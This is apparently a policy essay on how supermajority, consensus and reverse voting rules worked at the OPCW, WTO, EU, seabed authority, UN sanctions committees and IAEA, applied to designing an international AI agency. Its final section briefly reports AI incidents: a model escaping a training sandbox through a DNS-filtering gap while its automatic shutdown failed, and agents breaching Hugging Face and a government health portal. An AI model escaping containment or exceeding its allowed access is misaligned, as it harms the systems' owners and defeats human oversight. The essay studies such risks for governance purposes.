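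The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Eleven members can therefore prevent a stop by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. Asada (2006), in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called this a "red light" formula, because the Council can halt an inspection but does not have to approve it. He expected an inspection to follow a request almost automatically.

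Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Although the rule applies to both, it hurts only the accused, because the accuser would never have voted to stop the inspection it requested. If both sit on the Council and the threshold stays at 31, opponents need 31 of the other 39 votes, so nine of those members can save the inspection.

The Convention deals with abuse mostly after the event. Once the inspectors have reported, the Council reviews whether the request was within the Convention's scope and whether the accuser abused its right, and it can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost. During the inspection, the accused can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment and logging off computers. It can also dispute the site's boundaries, which can delay entry for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. Counting the 12 hours' notice before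 they arrive, the accused has up to five days to prepare. Asada cited experts who thought that traces of chemical agents would survive even a thorough cleaning in that time. An AI company could copy a model to another country and erase the original in an afternoon, so an agency using this procedure would need inspectors to secure the computers before any dispute over boundaries is settled.

### Why nobody has demanded one

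No government had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Yet the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without asking for an inspection of any of them, as Tucker noted in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*.

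Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 12 Council members in 2018, including the United States, that had condemned Syria's attacks and supported air strikes in response. That was one more than needed to stop the Council from blocking an inspection. The obstacles lie in what might happen before and after the vote, rather than in the vote itself.

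An accuser has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services obtained it. If the inspectors find nothing, many people will conclude that the accused is innocent, even if it moved the evidence or the accuser named the wrong building. Asada thought that this risk mattered a great deal to the United States, because a clean report would make unilateral action harder to justify. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, but the Convention allows no such refusal. A retaliatory request could therefore force the United States to choose between opening a sensitive site and openly breaking the Convention.

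Governments also disagree about when they may use the procedure. China, Iran and Russia have argued that an accuser must first exhaust every form of consultation. The EU has replied that consultation is only recommended, and the Convention's text supports the EU's reading. Members should consult first "whenever possible", but "without prejudice" to their right to demand an inspection. Tucker added that requesting an inspection gets politically harder the longer nobody uses the procedure, because the first request will look like an extraordinary act of hostility.

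Governments have turned to gentler methods instead. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia, under decisions of its members or at the request of governments that wanted help. The Council's November 2016 decision on Syria, which passed with the minimum 28 votes, also ordered twice-yearly inspections of a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. A challenge inspection of the same site would have needed only 11 members to refrain from voting to stop it. Western governments chose the route that needed more support, perhaps because a Council decision spread the responsibility and no single government had to put its name to a request.

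The gentler route was much slower. Greengarden recounts that on 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would come in ten days. Syria postponed the visit for security reasons, and the team got in on 25 February, more than five weeks after the first notice. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed the centre, although two rounds of inspections there had found nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden argues that the three states should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. It might still have found nothing, but it would have tested the suspicion before the bombing.

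### Fines for government deficits

EU ministers adopted a reverse rule because they had been too lenient with one another. EU governments are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In November 2003, finance ministers declined to act on the Commission's recommendations against France and Germany, which were both over the limit. The recommendations needed a qualified majority to pass, and governments with deficits of their own were reluctant to set a precedent.

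In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule for fining a eurozone country. A fine recommended by the European Commission now takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other eurozone governments rejects or amends it within ten days. According to the Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact*, eurozone governments have also promised, in a separate treaty, to support the Commission's recommendations at other steps of the procedure unless a qualified majority opposes them.

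The deficits of Spain and Portugal tested the rule in 2016. On 12 July the ministers found that neither country had done enough to reduce its deficit, as the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) records. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) explains that this finding legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, which was at most about €360 million for Portugal and €2 billion for Spain. The rules also allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine if the country gave good reasons, and on 27 July it recommended fines of zero.

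The reverse rule made this lenient recommendation as hard to block as a penalty would have been. The Portugal News reported that no qualified majority opposed it by midnight on 8 August, so it took effect automatically. Germany and France together had about half the population of the eurozone countries entitled to vote on Spain, so with one more government they could have kept the others from blocking whatever the Commission proposed, whether a fine of zero or €2 billion.

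Gros (2016), in *The second death of the Stability Pact*, blamed the Commission for giving up a power that ministers would have found very hard to override. That seems fair, though the reverse rule probably did not change the result. According to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*, the minister chairing the talks said governments did not want to reverse the Commission's proposals, so an ordinary vote would very likely have spared Spain and Portugal too. Ministers had made it hard for themselves to block a fine, but the Commission still had to deal with the same governments afterwards and had its own reasons not to humiliate two of them.

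### Mining plans that approve themselves

The International Seabed Authority's reverse rule protects companies from governments. Industrial countries secured it when they renegotiated the Authority's rules in 1994, because they feared that a majority on its Council would refuse qualified applicants for political reasons. Once the Legal and Technical Commission, a committee of experts, has recommended a company's plan, the Council can reject it only by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each of its chambers. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

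This rule lets a small group save a plan that most members oppose. The large investors in seabed mining have a four-member chamber within the 36-seat Council. If two of them support a plan, the chamber has no majority for rejection, and the plan survives even if every other Council member votes against it.

The experts' recommendation determines which rule applies. If they advise against a plan or make no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only by an ordinary two-thirds vote with no majority against it in any chamber. A majority of the experts can therefore shift the burden from a plan's supporters to its opponents by recommending the plan. The experts do much of their work in private, and governments that sponsor mining companies nominate some of them.

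A single government can also impose a deadline on the Council. In 2021 Nauru, a small island state sponsoring a mining company, invoked a provision that gave the Council two years to finish its regulations for commercial mining. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023. The 1994 agreement requires it to consider an application that arrives after such a deadline, even if the regulations are unfinished. Governments have disagreed over whether the automatic approval would apply to such an application.

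### Who gets to start the process

| Reverse rule | Who starts it | Votes needed to stop it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO ruling | A government with a complaint | Every member present | More than 600 complaints, no ruling rejected by vote |
| Challenge inspection | Any member | 31 of 41 within 12 hours | No requests by July 2025 |
| EU deficit fine | The European Commission | Qualified majority within 10 days | Zero fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016 |
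| Seabed plan | A company, with the experts' recommendation | Two-thirds of votes cast and a majority in each chamber, normally within 60 days | About 30 plans for exploration approved |

How often governments and companies use a reverse rule depends heavily on what they stand to gain. A government that wins a trade case may recover an export market, and a mining company obtains exclusive rights to part of the seabed. A government that demands a challenge inspection starts a quarrel and risks embarrassment, while the benefit goes to every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agency that let any government demand an inspection might receive few requests about dangers that threaten everyone and many that would help the requesting government's own companies.

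Reverse rules therefore give power to whoever can propose or trigger a measure, and abuse becomes most likely at that step. In the earlier model of a 35-member board, 15 governments always support an unwarranted halt order, and each of the other 20 has a 70% chance of opposing it. If cancelling the order takes 24 votes, the board can never cancel it, because at most 20 members would vote to do so. The board would also almost never cancel a warranted order that 12 hostile governments opposed. Because the board would let both kinds of order stand, whether orders are warranted would depend on who issues them. A careful and independent director might issue mostly warranted orders, but if the 15 governments could issue orders themselves, or choose the director, every order issued on a pretext would stand.

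Requiring fewer votes to cancel an order gives the board back some control. If 18 votes were needed, the board would cancel the order based on a pretext about 4% of the time, and if 12 were needed, about 89% of the time. But if everyone votes, letting 12 members cancel an order is the same as requiring 24 to pass it, so a hostile bloc of 12 could block an order under either rule.

An agency can reduce the danger by limiting which actions a reverse rule covers. A challenge inspection only establishes facts, and any penalty needs a separate vote under the ordinary rules. An AI agency could likewise let its inspectors enter a data centre unless three-quarters of the board objected within 12 hours, but require an ordinary supermajority to make the company delete a model. A director's halt order could also stand unless three-quarters of the board objected, but only for a few days, after which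 the board would have to vote on renewing it.

The charter would also have to protect the people who apply the rule. If the board could replace its director or chief inspector only by consensus, a government that feared inspections could wait for a term to end and then refuse every candidate, as the United States did with the appeal judges. The charter could keep an official in office until the board elected a successor, but governments that liked the incumbent would then have a reason to block the election. Letting a simple majority choose an interim successor after a fixed period would remove that incentive, but it would also let the majority choose who could trigger the agency's strongest powers.

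## Have high thresholds stopped abusive decisions?

Under a reverse rule, an abusive order stands unless many members vote to cancel it. An ordinary supermajority rule should protect better, because the sponsors have to find the votes. This is hard to check, because sponsors who expect to lose usually withdraw a proposal or never submit it, which leaves few records of the abuses a threshold prevented. Abusive decisions that pass do leave a tally and sometimes a court case, so the surviving evidence probably makes high thresholds look weaker than they are.

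A high threshold has stopped an abusive decision only if the defeated proposal was abusive, it would have passed under a weaker rule, and its sponsors did not later achieve the same result by other means. A failed vote alone does not prove this, because high thresholds also defeat good proposals.

### A test for abuse

Whether a decision was abusive depends on whether its sponsors had an improper purpose, such as crippling a rival, whether they lacked evidence for their stated reasons, and whether the accused had no fair chance to answer. These criteria are fairer than relying on the governments' own descriptions, since those that lose a vote tend to call the decision political and the winners call it enforcement. Purpose is the hardest to establish, because governments rarely admit to a bad motive and those voting together may have different ones. A decision is probably abusive if it fails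 on both evidence and procedure, and probably not if it passes on both, even if some of its sponsors stood to gain.

The OPCW's suspension of Syria in 2021 does fairly well on this test. Investigators had attributed four attacks to the Syrian air force. Syria claimed that terrorists had staged the most recent one. According to Quinn and Masterson, the investigators considered that explanation, found no concrete evidence for it, and asked Syria for material that it did not share. Syria also had 90 days to correct its declarations and several more months before the vote. One weakness of the procedure was that the investigators worked for the OPCW and no outside court reviewed their findings. Some sponsors may well have wanted a new government in Damascus, as Russia alleged, but the evidence still supported the suspension.

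The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 also rested on years of inspections and unanswered questions. The report to the Security Council in September 2026 is a harder case, because by then the United States, one of its sponsors, was at war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* noted that American forces had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that the sponsors had attacked the nuclear sites, disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext. A government at war with the accused is a poor judge of its conduct, but the Board reported the breach it had found before the bombing, as the IAEA Statute required. The report probably was not abusive, although the American motive deserves suspicion.

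### The dismissal of José Bustani

The clearest case of a two-thirds rule failing to prevent an abusive decision came at the OPCW in 2002. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had been its Director-General since 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005.

In late January 2002 the United States began working to remove Bustani. It first approached Brazil quietly, together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, according to an American official quoted by the Arms Control Association. The official said the last straw was his attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee. In March the State Department circulated about 30 complaints, including financial mismanagement, demoralised staff and ill-considered initiatives.

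Bustani gave a different explanation. He said that Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention and to his insistence on equal access for inspectors in every country, including the United States. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reported that an unnamed State Department official called the Iraq theory "silly".

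The complaints about management had some basis. Trevor Findlay, who headed VERTIC, a London research group on treaty verification, thought the American campaign clumsy but said that the OPCW's management and transparency needed a lot of improvement. A British minister told Parliament that a significant number of Executive Council members had lost confidence in Bustani, and that Britain had therefore wanted him to step down voluntarily (Hansard (2002)). Douglas Scott, the president of a Canadian disarmament group, argued in a paper for the delegates that none of the American charges was a legal ground for dismissal, and that about a quarter of them came from a shortage of money for which the United States was largely to blame.

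In March the United States asked the Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. The motion failed because it received only 17 of the 28 votes it needed, two-thirds of all 41 members. Five members voted against it, 18 abstained and one was absent. A State Department spokesman still said the vote showed that Bustani could no longer lead effectively. When Bustani refused to resign, the United States obtained a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which then had 145 members.

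Before the session, people disagreed about how many votes a dismissal would need. Bustani's assistant thought it would take 97, two-thirds of the whole membership, but the rule required only two-thirds of members present and voting. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, according to the roll call in OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). Because abstentions did not count, 37 of the 55 votes cast were enough. Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the abstainers had voted against dismissal.

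The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget and had reportedly threatened to withhold its contribution, which gave governments that disliked the motion a strong reason to abstain rather than oppose it. Brazilian newspapers alleged that Washington had also offered to pay other members' arrears in return for their support. The State Department denied this. Several governments did reportedly pay their arrears in the days or hours before the vote, which restored their right to take part.

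Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected that argument and set the dismissal aside. It found that the United States had properly obtained the special session, but that the Conference's reasons were "extremely vague", since its decision mentioned only a "lack of confidence". The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify removing a director-general, but held that he must still be able to defend himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such hearing.

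The dismissal was therefore procedurally flawed and largely unsupported by evidence, since the Conference never established which complaints were true. The purpose of the dismissal remains disputed. Bustani had also accused the Conference of misusing its authority under American pressure. The judges did not rule on that claim because they had already found enough grounds to set the decision aside, but they wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States. The dismissal was probably abusive, even if Bustani was a poor manager.

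Even a threshold of 85% of the votes cast would not have saved him, because 48 of 55 is 87%. Requiring a simple majority of all members would have saved him easily, since that meant 73 votes. Whether abstentions counted mattered more than whether the required fraction was one half or two-thirds.

The tribunal ruled 15 months after the vote. It awarded Bustani his lost pay plus €50,000 for moral injury, for which he had sought €1 million. He did not ask for his job back. By the time of the ruling, Gee, the deputy he had tried to remove, had run the organisation for three months, and the members had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina by acclamation. An AI agency director who could halt training runs would face similar pressure. Requiring an independent panel to find misconduct before any vote on dismissal would address the fault the tribunal identified, which no voting threshold can do.

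### How consensus kept people on a sanctions list

Bustani's opponents needed two-thirds of the votes cast. The UN's sanctions committees need consensus, yet they still imposed penalties on people who had no chance to defend themselves. Each committee consists of the 15 members of the Security Council. A government proposes a name, and if no member objects, every state must apply the sanctions, usually by freezing the person's assets and barring them from travel. The best-known committee, which deals with al-Qaida and dates from 1999, added many names after the attacks of September 2001.

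Because the committee decided by consensus, any of its 15 members could in principle have blocked a listing. But a member had little reason to quarrel with the United States over a stranger, particularly when the evidence was secret. A high threshold protects someone only if enough governments with votes care what happens to them. A company from a small country without a seat on an AI agency's board could lack protection for the same reason.

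The rule then made mistakes hard to correct. Listing a person changed the default from no sanctions to continued sanctions, and removing the name also required consensus. Any one of the 15 governments, including the one that had proposed the name, could keep it on the list indefinitely without giving a convincing reason.

Even the government that proposed listing a Belgian couple, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, could not get them removed. Belgium had put their names forward before its own criminal investigation was complete. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered it to seek their removal, and it did, but the committee did not agree. The UN's Human Rights Committee (2009), a panel of experts that monitors a treaty on civil and political rights, records its October 2008 finding that the listing had led to violations of two articles of the treaty, which protect freedom of movement and privacy.

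*Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) traces how the Security Council gradually changed the removal procedure. At first there was no way to request removal. From 2002 a person could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the name, but this did not help anyone whose government was unwilling. In 2006 the Council created a Focal Point, an office that forwarded requests to the committees without judging them.

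Courts put more pressure on the Council than its own members did. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, challenged his listing at the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2008 struck down the European measure against him. Governments began to fear that European states would stop enforcing UN sanctions. In 2009 the Council created the office of an Ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaida list. In 2011 it adopted negative consensus, which meant that all 15 members had to agree in order to reject an Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name. By January 2025 they had never done so.

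The reform seems to have worked where it applied. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 18 court challenges to UN listings before the Ombudsperson began work in 2010, and all but one concerned the al-Qaida list. That list has faced no challenges since 2016. All 17 challenges since 2017 came from people and companies on other lists, whose cases the Ombudsperson cannot review. Part of the decline could also be because fewer names were added and they were chosen more carefully.

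Most people under UN sanctions still lack this protection. In 2024 about 60% of listings, 520 of 864, were outside the Ombudsperson's mandate. That year the Council let the Focal Point gather information and write a full report on each request, but not make an explicit recommendation. Without a recommendation, a reverse rule has nothing to put into effect, and one committee member's objection can still keep a name on the list.

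Negative consensus also means that if the Ombudsperson wrongly recommends delisting a dangerous person, a single government can prevent the others from correcting the mistake. That risk seems acceptable for sanctions, since the committee can list the person again, but less acceptable for AI, since a company could train a dangerous model in the meantime.

An AI agency that cut off a company's chip supply would face the same choice about whether a ban continues or ends by default. If the board of 35 needed 24 votes both to impose the ban and to lift it, 12 governments could keep it in place even after the evidence for it had been discredited. If the ban instead expired after six months unless 24 members voted to renew it, 12 governments could end it by withholding their votes, and the accusers would have to prove their case again to keep it.

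### Recounting the votes

Another way to examine thresholds is to apply different rules to past votes. In the table, "all members" includes those that were absent or had lost their vote over arrears. The last three columns each give the number of yes votes needed and the result.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstained | Two-thirds of votes cast | Majority of all members | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
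| Call on Bustani to resign, March 2002 | 17–5–18 | 15, passes | 21, fails | 28, fails |
| Dismiss Bustani, April 2002 | 48–7–43 | 37, passes | 73, fails | 97, fails |
| Suspend Syria's rights, April 2021 | 87–15–34 | 68, passes | 97, fails | 129, fails |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 15, passes | 18, passes | 24, fails |
| Iran, November 2025 | 19–3–12 | 15, passes | 18, passes | 24, fails |
| Iran, June 2026 | 21–3–10 | 16, passes | 18, passes | 24, fails |
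| Iran, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | 18, passes | 18, passes | 24, fails |

Requiring two-thirds of all members would have stopped Bustani's dismissal, which was probably abusive, but also every other decision in the table, including the well-supported suspension of Syria. A threshold of two-thirds of the votes cast would have stopped none of them, so neither rule would have blocked the dismissal alone.

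No threshold based on votes cast could have blocked Bustani's dismissal without also blocking Syria's suspension. The dismissal won 87% of those votes and the suspension 85%, while the Iran resolutions won between 86% and 88%. The sign of trouble was the number of governments that refused to take sides. Of all OPCW members, 33% supported the dismissal and 45% supported the suspension. A charter could therefore require two-thirds of the votes cast and also yes votes from at least 40% of all members. That rule would have blocked the dismissal and allowed the suspension, but such a figure is easy to find in hindsight. The rule would also have blocked the export restrictions that the OPCW recommended against Syria in 2023, which 36% of members supported.

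Whether the September 2026 resolution would have passed depends on how a charter treats members in arrears. One member had lost its vote over unpaid contributions. A two-thirds rule would have required 24 votes if it counted that member and 23 if it counted only the other 34, and the resolution received 23. The other three Iran resolutions would have failed either way.

Recounts assume that governments would have voted the same way under another rule, but they probably would not have. If the sponsors had needed 24 votes in September 2026, one more than they got, they would have pressed the eight abstainers harder or offered them milder wording. Iran would have changed its approach too, since it could have asked hesitant governments to abstain rather than vote no. The OPCW Council's 2016 decision on Syria passed with exactly the 28 votes required, which suggests that sponsors keep bargaining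 until they have enough.

The result for Bustani's dismissal is more secure, because even if all 43 abstainers had voted yes, the United States would have had 91 votes, six short of two-thirds of the membership. It would have had to persuade absent governments to come to The Hague or to pay their arrears. Syria's suspension would also have fallen short if every abstainer had voted yes, with 121 of the 129 votes needed. Requiring this many votes in a large plenary prevents abuse mainly by blocking nearly every decision on which members disagree.

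### Proposals that failed

There are few visible cases of abusive proposals failing because they lacked a supermajority. The best example is the American motion against Bustani in the Executive Council in March 2002. It had much the same faults as his later dismissal, and more than three times as many governments supported it as opposed it. It would have passed if the Council had counted only the votes cast. The motion could not by itself have removed Bustani, but a formal call from the Council for him to resign would have made his position much weaker.

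In November 2018, the OPCW's Conference voted 82 to 30 against a Russian-backed draft to curb the organisation's new power to attribute blame (The Moscow Times, 2018). This is not a case of a high threshold stopping an abusive decision, because the draft would also have failed under a simple majority. Its supporters also had an arguable legal case, even if some of them wanted to shield Syria.

High thresholds may also have stopped abusive drafts that nobody put to a vote. FDD suggests that Western governments held back measures against Russia because they feared losing, which may be an example of a threshold deterring a proposal. But without a text or a vote count, nobody can tell whether the measures would have been abusive or justified.

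The motion against Bustani failed under the Council's voting rule, and an ordinary budget failed under the same rule by a single vote in October 2018. In both cases the sponsors took their proposal to the Conference, where abstentions did not count, and won the next month.

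## Have high thresholds delayed urgent decisions?

The OPCW Council's two-thirds rule delayed the 2019 budget by about a month, which did little harm. A month could be far too long for a board that has to stop a dangerous training run. But a lower threshold directly shortens only the time spent finding enough votes, and an agency can also lose time detecting a problem, investigating it, and getting its decision carried out.

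Even after an investigation is finished, sponsors may delay a vote until the next scheduled meeting, the end of negotiations, or a better political moment. The threshold caused the delay only if they wanted to act sooner and could not find the votes.

### Iran

Most of the delay over Iran came before the Board of Governors had anything to vote on. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme at several sites until the early 2000s. The Iran Primer notes that the agency began investigating those sites only in 2018. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions pressing Iran to cooperate, and the last asked for a comprehensive report. Governments received that report on 31 May 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by MyJoyOnline. The Board found Iran in non-compliance 12 days later.

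| Period | Length | What happened | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s to 2018 | About 15 years | The work stayed hidden | Detection (longest) |
| 2018 to May 2025 | About 7 years | Inspectors sought explanations | Investigation |
| 31 May to 12 June 2025 | 12 days | The Board debated and voted | Search for votes |
| June 2025 to September 2026 | 15 months | The Board did not report Iran | Mostly the sponsors' choice |
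| From 9 September 2026 | Unfinished | Iran kept inspectors out of bombed sites | Carrying out |

Detection looks faster if the breach is defined more narrowly. According to IAEA (2025), the finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time, which inspectors could see as it happened. On that definition, the investigation took the longest of any stage.

The 15 months between the finding and the report to the Security Council are harder to explain. The 19 votes for the finding would also have been enough for a report, so the sponsors did not lack a majority. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that a report had been under consideration since June 2025. On 10 June 2026, the resolution in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) still left the report's timing open.

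The sponsors had several reasons to wait. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and UN sanctions returned by a separate route in September 2025, so a report could achieve less. Each vote also risked making Iran less cooperative. After the November 2025 resolution, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The sponsors may also have wanted a larger majority. They had gained four votes by September 2026, although they did not need them.

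The Board has moved much faster under the same rule. In April 1993 it found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council in a single resolution. In 2005 and 2006 it took a little over four months to complete the same two steps for Iran. The threshold was a simple majority each time, so it cannot explain why the time taken to report ranged from a day to 15 months.

### Syria

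The three attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah, on 24, 25 and 30 March 2017, became known almost immediately. By November, OPCW fact-finders had concluded that sarin was very probably used in the last of them. Yet the Conference did not suspend Syria's rights until April 2021, 49 months after the attacks.

| Period | Months | What happened | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to November 2017 | 8 | Fact-finders examined the attacks | Investigation |
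| November 2017 to June 2018 | 7 | Nobody had a mandate to assign blame | Russia's Security Council veto |
| June 2018 to June 2019 | 12 | The OPCW set up a new team | Carrying out the new mandate |
| June 2019 to April 2020 | 10 | The team traced the attacks to the Syrian air force | Investigation |
| April to July 2020 | 3 | The Executive Council agreed on an ultimatum | Search for votes and waiting for a session |
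| July to October 2020 | 3 | Syria had 90 days to comply | Carrying out |
| October 2020 to April 2021 | 6 | The Conference put off the decision | Pandemic |

Investigation took the longest, at 18 months. The veto accounts directly for seven of those months, and indirectly for most of the year the OPCW spent replacing the joint inquiry that Russia had ended.

An attack on another town suggests how long the veto delayed a finding on Ltamenah. On 4 April 2017, five days after the last attack on Ltamenah, a sarin strike hit Khan Shaykhun. The joint inquiry blamed Syria that October, less than seven months later. According to The Trench, Russia then vetoed the renewal of the inquiry's mandate. Nobody formally blamed Syria for Ltamenah until April 2020. The cases differ because the Khan Shaykhun strike killed far more people and the inquiry gave it priority. Still, if the inquiry had continued,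 it could plausibly have dealt with Ltamenah a year or two sooner.

The OPCW's two-thirds rules added little delay by comparison. The Executive Council issued the July 2020 ultimatum, which Masterson describes, at its first regular session after the investigators' report three months earlier. The sponsors had to find 28 votes in that time, so the threshold may have caused some delay, but the Council probably would not have met much earlier anyway. That autumn, pandemic restrictions split the Conference's annual session in two. The first part, on 30 November and 1 December, dealt mainly with an urgent budget, so the Conference left Syria until the second.

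Both timelines end in a decision, so they understate the harm that high thresholds do. When sponsors never find the votes, the delay has no end date and can't be measured. Consensus has caused longer delays that are easier to attribute to the voting rule, such as the seven years it took to bring HFCs under the Montreal Protocol and the unfilled vacancies on the WTO's appeals court.

### The veto as a second hurdle

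The IAEA Board can refer a case to the Security Council but cannot make it act. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board reported Iran, the Security Council voted on a related American proposal to extend the mandate of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) gives the vote as 11 to 2 with two abstentions. The proposal had more than the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China vetoed it.

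The American representative said the expert panel would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia replied that the sanctions had returned illegally, so the panel had no legal basis. China blamed the United States for the impasse, citing its withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and its strikes on Iran during negotiations. These complaints deserve some weight, but the proposal would only have let experts report on whether governments were applying existing penalties, without adding new ones.

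Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. It can make governments explain a veto in public but cannot override it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the debate on the Iran veto, held on 1 October, the last day allowed. On 27 October the Security Council met after the Board's referral, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi again asked Iran to let inspectors in. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic.

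The Security Council was slow even when its permanent members agreed. After the Board reported Iran in February 2006, the Council took almost six months to order a halt to enrichment and nearly eleven to impose its first sanctions.

UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 despite Russian and Chinese opposition because the Security Council's permanent members had agreed to a "snapback" when they approved the nuclear deal in 2015. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, which favoured the governments that wanted sanctions. Britain, France and Germany complained in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

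Snapback removed the need to find votes in a crisis, but it could not make governments cooperate afterwards. Secretary-General Guterres proposed experts to monitor the restored sanctions, but AP reported that they never won approval. France has suggested that a group of like-minded states monitor the sanctions instead, as happened after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024.

### What made consensus fast

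The OPCW's Executive Council issued its 2020 ultimatum to Syria more than three years after the attacks, but in 2013 it had acted within 13 days of a US-Russian agreement. On 21 August of that year, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria in response. On 14 September, American and Russian negotiators in Geneva agreed on a framework for eliminating Syria's chemical weapons. The Executive Council turned the framework into a detailed plan, which it adopted by consensus on 27 September. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously that night, and inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for Syria.

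Any of the Council's 41 members could have objected, but Syria's allies had no reason to obstruct the deal, because Syria's main protector had helped to write it and Syria preferred it to an American attack. The 13 days also exclude the hardest bargaining, when the great powers spent 24 days after the attack on Ghouta reaching their own agreement. Counted from that attack, the decision took 37 days.

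The OPCW decided quickly, but the last of Syria's declared chemicals did not leave the country until June 2014, about nine months later. Syria had also left some of its weapons out of its declaration, so the OPCW had to return to the slow work of detecting and investigating them.

Governments also moved quickly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in the Soviet Union on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By mid-May, the leaders of the seven largest Western economies and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international early-warning system. Experts in Vienna drafted two conventions in under four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted them by consensus on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

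One convention requires a government to notify others at once if an accident could spread significant radiation across a border, and the other arranges emergency help. The drafters could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The notification convention took effect after only a month because it needed just three states to accept it.

These duties also required little of governments, which did not have to close or rebuild any reactors and could choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments adopted a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. A consensus rule is therefore no great obstacle when the major powers already agree and the measure requires little of them. An order to stop one of their leading companies would rarely meet either condition.

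### How fast AI decisions have to be

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how short the same stages can be in AI. An internal model in a restricted training environment found and used a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Although there was no vote, carrying out the decision took longer than the other stages.

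OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, but a board of governments still could not take part in decisions on this timescale. Even the 12-hour period for blocking a chemical weapons inspection would be too long.

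Other AI dangers develop slowly enough for governments to act if they know about them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the first signs weeks earlier, which would have given a board time to meet, but those signs were inside the company. Another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health portal in June, and the authorities learned of it only in September. For incidents like these, a duty to report within hours would save more time than a lower voting threshold.

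Many important decisions also follow a schedule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use, and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If an agency received such documents a few weeks before each step, its board could vote before the danger arose. The table below estimates how much time different decisions allow.

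| Time available | Decision | Who could act in time | What the board could authorise in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Stop a model that is reaching outside systems | The company | A duty to stop, and regular tests of the shutdown system |
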